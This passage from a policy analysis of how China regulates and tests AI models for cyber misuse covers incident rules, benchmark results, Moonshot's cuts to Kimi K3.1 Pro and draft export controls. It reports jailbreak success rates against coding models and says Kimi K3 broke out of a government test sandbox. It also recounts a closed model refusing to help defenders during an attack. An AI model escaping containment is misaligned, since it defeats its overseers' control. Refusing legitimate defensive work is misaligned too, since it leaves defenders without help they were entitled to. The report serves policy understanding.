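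Concordia AI concluded that Article 20 creates no binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It noted that the article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what the state will do. The law's text supports this reading, since Article 20 commits the state, not developers, to strengthening supervision, and the penalty chapter has no fine for breaching it.

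Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences rates the clause more highly. In an interview with Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), he called it a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. The two views are compatible if officials later use the clause to justify detailed rules. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the clause as part of a move towards regulation by sector.

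Other parts of the amendment have more immediate consequences for cyberattacks. It raised fines and widened the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A network operator that neglects its protection duties can now be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as a critical system losing its main functions. Article 77 applies to foreign organisations and individuals who endanger China's cybersecurity, and lets the authorities freeze their assets in severe cases. A foreign hacker clearly falls under it, but a foreign developer whose model the hacker used does so only if supplying the model counts as endangering China's cybersecurity.

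### TC260's emergency response guideline

TC260 released a practice guideline on AI emergency response on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. It is mainly for companies that provide AI services. According to Concordia AI, the guideline has three classes of incident.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Content security | Illegal or harmful output, including advice on hacking or stealing data |
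| Data security | Leaks, tampering, poisoned data |
| Cyberattack | Tampering with a model, or flooding a service with traffic until it stops working |

The chatbot incident in the worked example would fall under content security because the chatbot shared an attack technique, while the "cyberattack" class covers attacks on the AI service itself. A provider that follows the guideline would therefore treat the exploit code as an incident even though its own systems worked normally. The guideline deals with misuse more directly than the cyberattack row in version 1.0's countermeasure table.

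The guideline grades each incident by the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Level 1, "especially major", includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Levels 3 and 4 are "significant" and "general". A single piece of exploit code might initially be graded level 4, but the provider would have to reconsider the grade if a customer used the code to shut down a bank.

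The recommended response has four steps:

1. Prepare by setting up a response team, running drills and keeping test libraries up to date.
2. Monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts.
3. Respond by classifying the incident, containing it and reporting it to regulators. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model.
4. Review the incident afterwards and update the response plan.

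A provider that detected the request for exploit code could use these steps to block similar future requests from other customers. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guideline and none to loss of control. Concordia AI also described the reporting step as a requirement, but the guideline is advisory, so any legal duty to report must come from other rules.

### Reporting a cybersecurity incident

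Those rules are in measures that the CAC issued on 11 September 2025 and that have been in force since 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that they build on duties in existing laws, including Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law. The measures apply to network operators in China, meaning those who own or manage networks or provide network services.

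An incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) lists cyberattacks, software flaws, human actions and natural causes among the possible origins. Operators must report an incident once it reaches the "relatively large" level. A leak of more than 1 million people's personal information meets that threshold, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

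The deadlines depend on the operator, as set out in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

| Operator affected | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | Cybersecurity authority and police | 1 hour |
| Central government agency or affiliated institution | Its cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours |
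| Any other network operator | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

The same rules apply to AI-enabled attacks as to any others. If hackers used code written by a chatbot to steal 1.2 million customers' details from an online shop, the shop would have four hours to report the incident after becoming aware of it. A power company would have one hour if hackers disrupted its critical systems. A shop that lost only 40 logins would probably not have to notify the cyberspace office, unless the attack met the threshold another way. Operators must also report suspected crimes to the police immediately. The measures list this requirement among the procedures for larger incidents, so whether it applies to small ones is less certain.

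The first report covers the affected systems, the time, the damage, the response and, for ransomware, the sum demanded. It should also include leads on the attackers, their methods and the vulnerabilities they exploited. An operator that cannot establish everything in time may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. The operator then submits a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Operators are not specifically required to report whether the attacker used AI, although they could mention it under the attack method. Officials therefore may not get a reliable count of AI-enabled attacks from these reports.

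The model's provider has no clear duty to report an attack on somebody else. It must report if the incident harms its own network, for instance when an intruder steals its users' data. In the worked example, the shop suffered the harm and the provider's systems worked as usual. SB 53 and the EU Code, by contrast, can require the developer to report. A Chinese provider may still report voluntarily, since the CAC encourages outside organisations and individuals to do so and runs a hotline, 12387.

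The CAC can impose heavier penalties if a late or false report causes significant harm, and lighter ones or none if the operator took proper precautions and reported as required. Under the Cybersecurity Law, fines for neglecting incident duties begin at 10,000 yuan and rise with the severity of the consequences.

### Plans for an AI law

Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* confirms that China has not yet adopted a comprehensive AI statute. Such a statute could give developers duties that the present laws do not. The legislature dropped the subject from its 2025 agenda, but work has since resumed. On 11 May 2026, the State Council published a plan to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's more cautious plan, published the same day, called for the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation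 but left the timing of any review open. Zhi told Legal Daily that this makes the legislation a preparatory item.

Zhi favours rules for particular sectors first and a single law once officials better understand the technology, its uses and the existing regulation. Local rules could provide some of that understanding. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI legislation as useful preparation for national safety rules. A gradual approach would let lawmakers learn from filing and the grading standard before they set duties in statute. Until then, developers' responsibility for cyber misuse would depend on older laws.

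Four groups of scholars have published drafts of their own. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and China University of Political Science and Law produced the first two. Nanjing University followed on 9 April 2026 with an "AI Basic Law", which AI Safety in China describes as a short statement of principles to support more specific rules. Zhejiang University released the latest in October. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the Zhejiang draft has specific provisions on users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small businesses. These reported priorities do not indicate any limit on a model's cyber capability.

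Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of the first two proposals, were more explicit about dangerous models in a *Science* article written with other legal and industry experts. According to Concordia AI's summary, they noted that Chinese regulation focuses on AI services and exempts research and the open-source release of models. They acknowledged that misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks", and recommended more caution with the most advanced ones and better evidence from developers of their safety measures. A law along these lines might require developers to show before release how much a model helps cyberattackers. Neither Article 29 nor the criminal offences now require this.

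## How Chinese models are tested and released

Chinese law does not require developers to measure how much a model would help a cyberattacker before they release it. State-backed and independent testers have begun to measure this, but poor results mostly have no consequences for the model. In autumn 2026, several Chinese companies also reduced their models' hacking skills or withheld a new model's parameters. The government was preparing export controls on the same skills at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the companies were responding to the risk and how much to the expected rules.

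### CAICT's test of coding models

In November 2025, CAICT published its full security results for coding models for the first time. The results covered 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). According to Concordia AI, CAICT used three kinds of task to test for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware.

| Task | What the model does | Result on misuse |
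|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | Writes a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes |
| Code-to-code | Rewrites an existing program | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code-to-text | Explains a program in words | Lower potential for misuse |

At these rates, 1,000 attempts by people without expertise would produce about 327 working attack programs. If the 9.5 per cent refers to all outputs, about 95 of the programs would be ready to use. The others would need adapting, which a beginner might find difficult but could ask the model to help with. CAICT also tried advanced prompt attacks, which are requests designed to get past a model's refusals. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of them.

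CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". These ratings cover malfunctions as well as misuse, so a medium rating could partly reflect buggy code. Concordia AI concluded from the overall results that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 95 per cent refusal rate in the national standard on generative AI services, because CAICT's prompt attacks were probably harder than the standard's questions, which do not have to cover malicious code.

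CAICT's figures don't measure uplift, because they don't show how often the same non-experts would have succeeded with a search engine and no model. Writing the code is also only one part of an attack. PACEbench, a benchmark from researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests more of the process. It has models attack simulated networks with several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. Seven frontier models managed some simple tasks with a single vulnerability but did much worse in the larger networks. None got past defences such as web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks.

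In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated network attack in a British and American government test, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### AI Safety Benchmark 2.0

CAICT widened its testing programme on 10 February 2026 with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The original benchmark, from 2024, covered the safety of content, resistance to adversarial prompts and the safety of applications. AI Safety in China lists three additions:

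- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport; and
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

Cyber misuse could come under the frontier heading, as misuse in a dangerous domain, or under the heading for agents. Testing agents would reveal more about attacks, because the tester can see whether an agent carries out an order to break into a computer, rather than only whether a chatbot writes the code.

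The first results from 2026 concern agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This may be because Chinese developers have had to control their models' content for years, while the rules have covered agents' actions much less.

CAICT has not published results for most of the new subjects. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of them, and AI Safety in China said it was unclear when the rest would follow. In 2025, CAICT published results for only a small part of the original benchmark, which gives some reason to doubt that it will publish results for all the new subjects.

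CAICT has usually published its benchmark results without naming the models. A bank choosing a coding assistant therefore cannot use the results to avoid the worst models, and the developers of those models face little public pressure to improve them.

### Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Concordia AI runs its own tests through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as an effort to evaluate safety independently. In May 2026, it reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control was stagnating. AI Safety in China (2026) reported that, in the August update, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

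Part of that rise may come from how Concordia AI measured it. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, less than four weeks before the update, and new tests can raise a score even if the models have not changed. A risk index can also rise because models have become more capable, even while their safeguards improve. The two announcements describe frontier risks in general, so cyber risk may have risen by more or less than the reported rise.

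Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institution, have also written a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. It is separate from TC260's Framework, and its cyber thresholds are closer in form to those in Western developers' safety policies. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark risks that a developer should not accept. A developer that adopts it has to assess what its model can do for an attacker and compare the result with a limit, a step that TC260's Framework does not include.

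No Chinese company has to adopt these thresholds. They could still influence national standards, because Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and Concordia AI is a member.

The laboratory has much of the expertise needed to test other companies' models against such limits. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes it as perhaps the most technically capable evaluator of frontier models in China. The laboratory trains large models and maintains OpenCompass, a system that runs hundreds of benchmarks. But because it develops its own models, it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or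 that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval.

| Test | Who runs it | Consequence of a poor cyber result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment for filing | The provider or an organisation it hires, for the CAC | The standard requires no test for malicious code |
| Coding tests and AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | CAICT | None known; results usually anonymous |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | Publicity |
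| Model evaluations | Shanghai AI Laboratory | No automatic effect on approval |

The assessment for filing is the only one of these tests that the CAC requires.

### What a developer gives up with open weights

Account checks, filters on requests and answers, suspensions, and most of the controls TC260 recommends for providers depend on the provider running the service. After someone downloads a model, only its trained refusals remain, and further training may remove them.

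Some models have few safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models, evaluated Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. K3's safeguards did not block the development of exploits or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot could have added filters to its own service afterwards, but not to downloaded copies.

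Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is far too large to run on a home computer, which is a practical obstacle to criminal use. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. An organised gang could still rent enough machines or use a company that hosts the model for others. K3's licence requires larger hosts to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, which gives Moonshot some influence over them, but a host that serves criminals may ignore the licence.

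In October 2026, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This does not show whether the attackers ran the model themselves or how much it helped them.

### How far Chinese open models trail the frontier

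In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. An attacker could therefore download a model with roughly the cyber skills that the best closed models had offered four to seven months earlier with their developers' safeguards in place. UK AISI warned that defenders had "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

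The estimate applies to narrow cyber tasks, and UK AISI found a larger gap on some of its other tests. Clark suspects that open models can look strong on benchmarks but adapt less well to unfamiliar problems. He co-founded Anthropic, whose closed models compete with open ones, but the larger gap on other tests supports his view. A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in skill, because six months of fast progress can separate two models more than a year of slow progress. It also doesn't show how many real attacks will follow, because that depends partly on the victims' defences.

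*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported similar results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by 27 July. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of exploit development. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interprets the result as a lag of about six months. TechInformed adds that the evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model. Their overall estimate relied on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain.

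Ding and Anderson report that K3 also broke out of one of UK AISI's test environments but did not try to break into other companies' websites. A developer cannot address this kind of autonomous behavior by screening customers, and an open-weight developer has to rely on everyone who runs the model to isolate it properly.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. This limits the model's abilities rather than what customers may ask of it. If someone downloads the model and runs it themselves, this kind of limit is more likely to remain in place than a filter on Moonshot's servers.

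Moonshot found cyber-related material in two parts of its training process and removed it from both, but kept the general coding skills, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Some of the material was in the text for "mid-training", a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning. The rest, which included exercises in finding vulnerabilities, was in the environments for reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

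It then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not gone through these changes. On an internal benchmark of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent and K3.1 Pro 81.0 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better than K3, so attackers who downloaded it gained a more capable tool.

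The scores that ITHome published when the weights came out put this in context.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | – | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 100 | 42.4 | – |

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own benchmark, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which is consistent with that promise. But the promise still allows a company to publish a very capable hacking model, provided that someone else has a better one. If "absolute frontier" includes closed American models, K3.1 Pro is far below the limit, and each new model from OpenAI or Anthropic raises that limit further.

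Outsiders have not verified the figures. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch but noted that nobody could check it until the company released the weights. Moonshot released them on 5 November, so researchers can now test the model themselves. The effect of the filtering will be harder to check because the comparison relies on an internal benchmark and an unreleased version of the model. It is also unclear how much it would cost to teach the missing skills back to the model, given that descriptions of software flaws are easy to find online.

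Other Chinese companies have taken different precautions. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, which keeps the provider's controls in place but gives up the benefits of openness for that model. Z.AI carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing the weights. The warnings give defenders time to fix known flaws, but do not address flaws that someone later finds with the model.

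### The Chinese case for and against open release

Moonshot argues that open models improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. An incident in July 2026 supports this. According to Graylin and colleagues, an American closed model refused to help defend Hugging Face against an attack by OpenAI's agents, so the defenders used GLM-5.2 instead. The closed model's safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and version 1.0's advice to remove features that could be abused has the same problem.

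Much of the case for openness is about business and national strategy. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says open weights have won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open weights support China's chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. President Xi Jinping made openness a central theme of his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

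Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they allowed all three. That seems to describe the outcome correctly, but the releases do not show that officials examined the models' cyber capabilities first, and no public rule required them to.

The objections are partly commercial. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, its researchers favoured open release while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. A company may therefore close its best model for reasons unrelated to hackers. Laboratory leaders who spoke to Graylin described Alibaba's move towards closed models as a business decision and said the government had not pressed them to close theirs.

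The security objection has become more prominent as models have improved. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models' cyber ability would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, had argued earlier in the year that open models did not yet urgently need regulation, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They noted that China lacked adequate ways to assess open models' risks or to track how the models spread. As AI Safety in China describes their proposal, a permanent centre would assess open models and sort them into three tiers:

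1. limited risk, for models with low capability or restricted distribution;
2. medium risk, for models with both civilian and harmful uses whose distribution developers can control; and
3. high risk, for capable models that would pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious actors.

This would suit cyber misuse better than version 2.0's grading method in one respect, because it considers what happens if the wrong person obtains the model. A developer could not lower the grade by showing that its customers use the model responsibly. The Jamestown Foundation also thinks the government may introduce some form of tiered governance for open models. Neither source specifies how skilled at hacking a model would have to be to reach the top tier.

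### The draft export controls

The clearest policy change came on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, by ChinaTalk's count. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

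Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists AI with high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself among the technologies that companies could not export at all. AI systems that find and exploit vulnerabilities would need an export licence. So would frontier models that have two trillion or more parameters, were trained with at least 10^26 operations, or rank in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard. According to The Straits Times, the size and ranking conditions would apply only to models trained on "important data", which would cover fewer models.

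Colville reports that each entry in the draft comes with technical benchmarks, so the draft, unlike the Framework, would set limits on models' hacking skill. But the limits would apply only to exports. A company could still offer the same model to customers in China, including criminals who attack Chinese hospitals or banks.

The draft's effect on open weights is less clear. Publishing a model online makes it available abroad, but the controls would not cover open-source technology that is already public. For other open-source exports, the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. An automatic licence could mean only a form and a short wait, or it could let officials examine a model before its release. Colville considers this the key question. AI Safety in China described the controls as "not the end of open weight" in a headline.

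One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of any of the 40 technologies while the ministries consider the draft. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the draft was under consideration, although the model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it above the proposed size limit. In mid-November, Ding and Anderson still described the export ban as a proposal.

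The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent non-state and malicious actors from using AI against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. Some analysts suspect other motives. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference had already questioned whether talk of export limits came from concern about safety or from fear of losing technology and know-how. The draft supports both views. It covers solar panels and cell therapies, which have nothing to do with rogue AI. But it also singles out models that escape sandboxes or copy themselves, which a government concerned only with its technological lead would have little reason to do.

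### Compliance or concern about the risk?

Graylin's impression after visiting Shanghai was that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Several developers argued that American chip restrictions make things worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut back on testing. They have an interest in saying so, but testing does compete for chips with training and serving customers.

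Triolo, in the same collection, saw a safety community that had matured a great deal in a year. This conflicts with Graylin's account less than it seems to, because Triolo's evidence comes mainly from institutes that evaluate models and Graylin's from the companies that build them. More testing by institutes does not show that companies act on the results. In October, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. This is better evidence of change inside a company, but it does not show whether the department can delay a model's release.

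Moonshot's cuts are the best test case so far. The company must have decided on them before the ministries published the draft export controls, although it announced them eight days afterwards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as having had much more post-training than K3, and the company could hardly have filtered the data, trained the model and compared two versions in eight days. The government may still have influenced the decision, since Reuters and the Financial Times had reported in July that officials had met technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their most capable models. Moonshot may have anticipated the rule, worried about the harm, or both. Z.AI also took precautions with GLM-5.3 before the draft was published. AI Safety in China was already reporting a staged release on 10 September.

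If Graylin is right about the laboratories, they may respond quickly to a specific rule on cyber capability, just as they learned to control political content. More than a year after version 1.0 listed AI-enabled cyberattacks, CAICT found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards. The reported cuts and withheld weights came while officials were considering legally binding limits.
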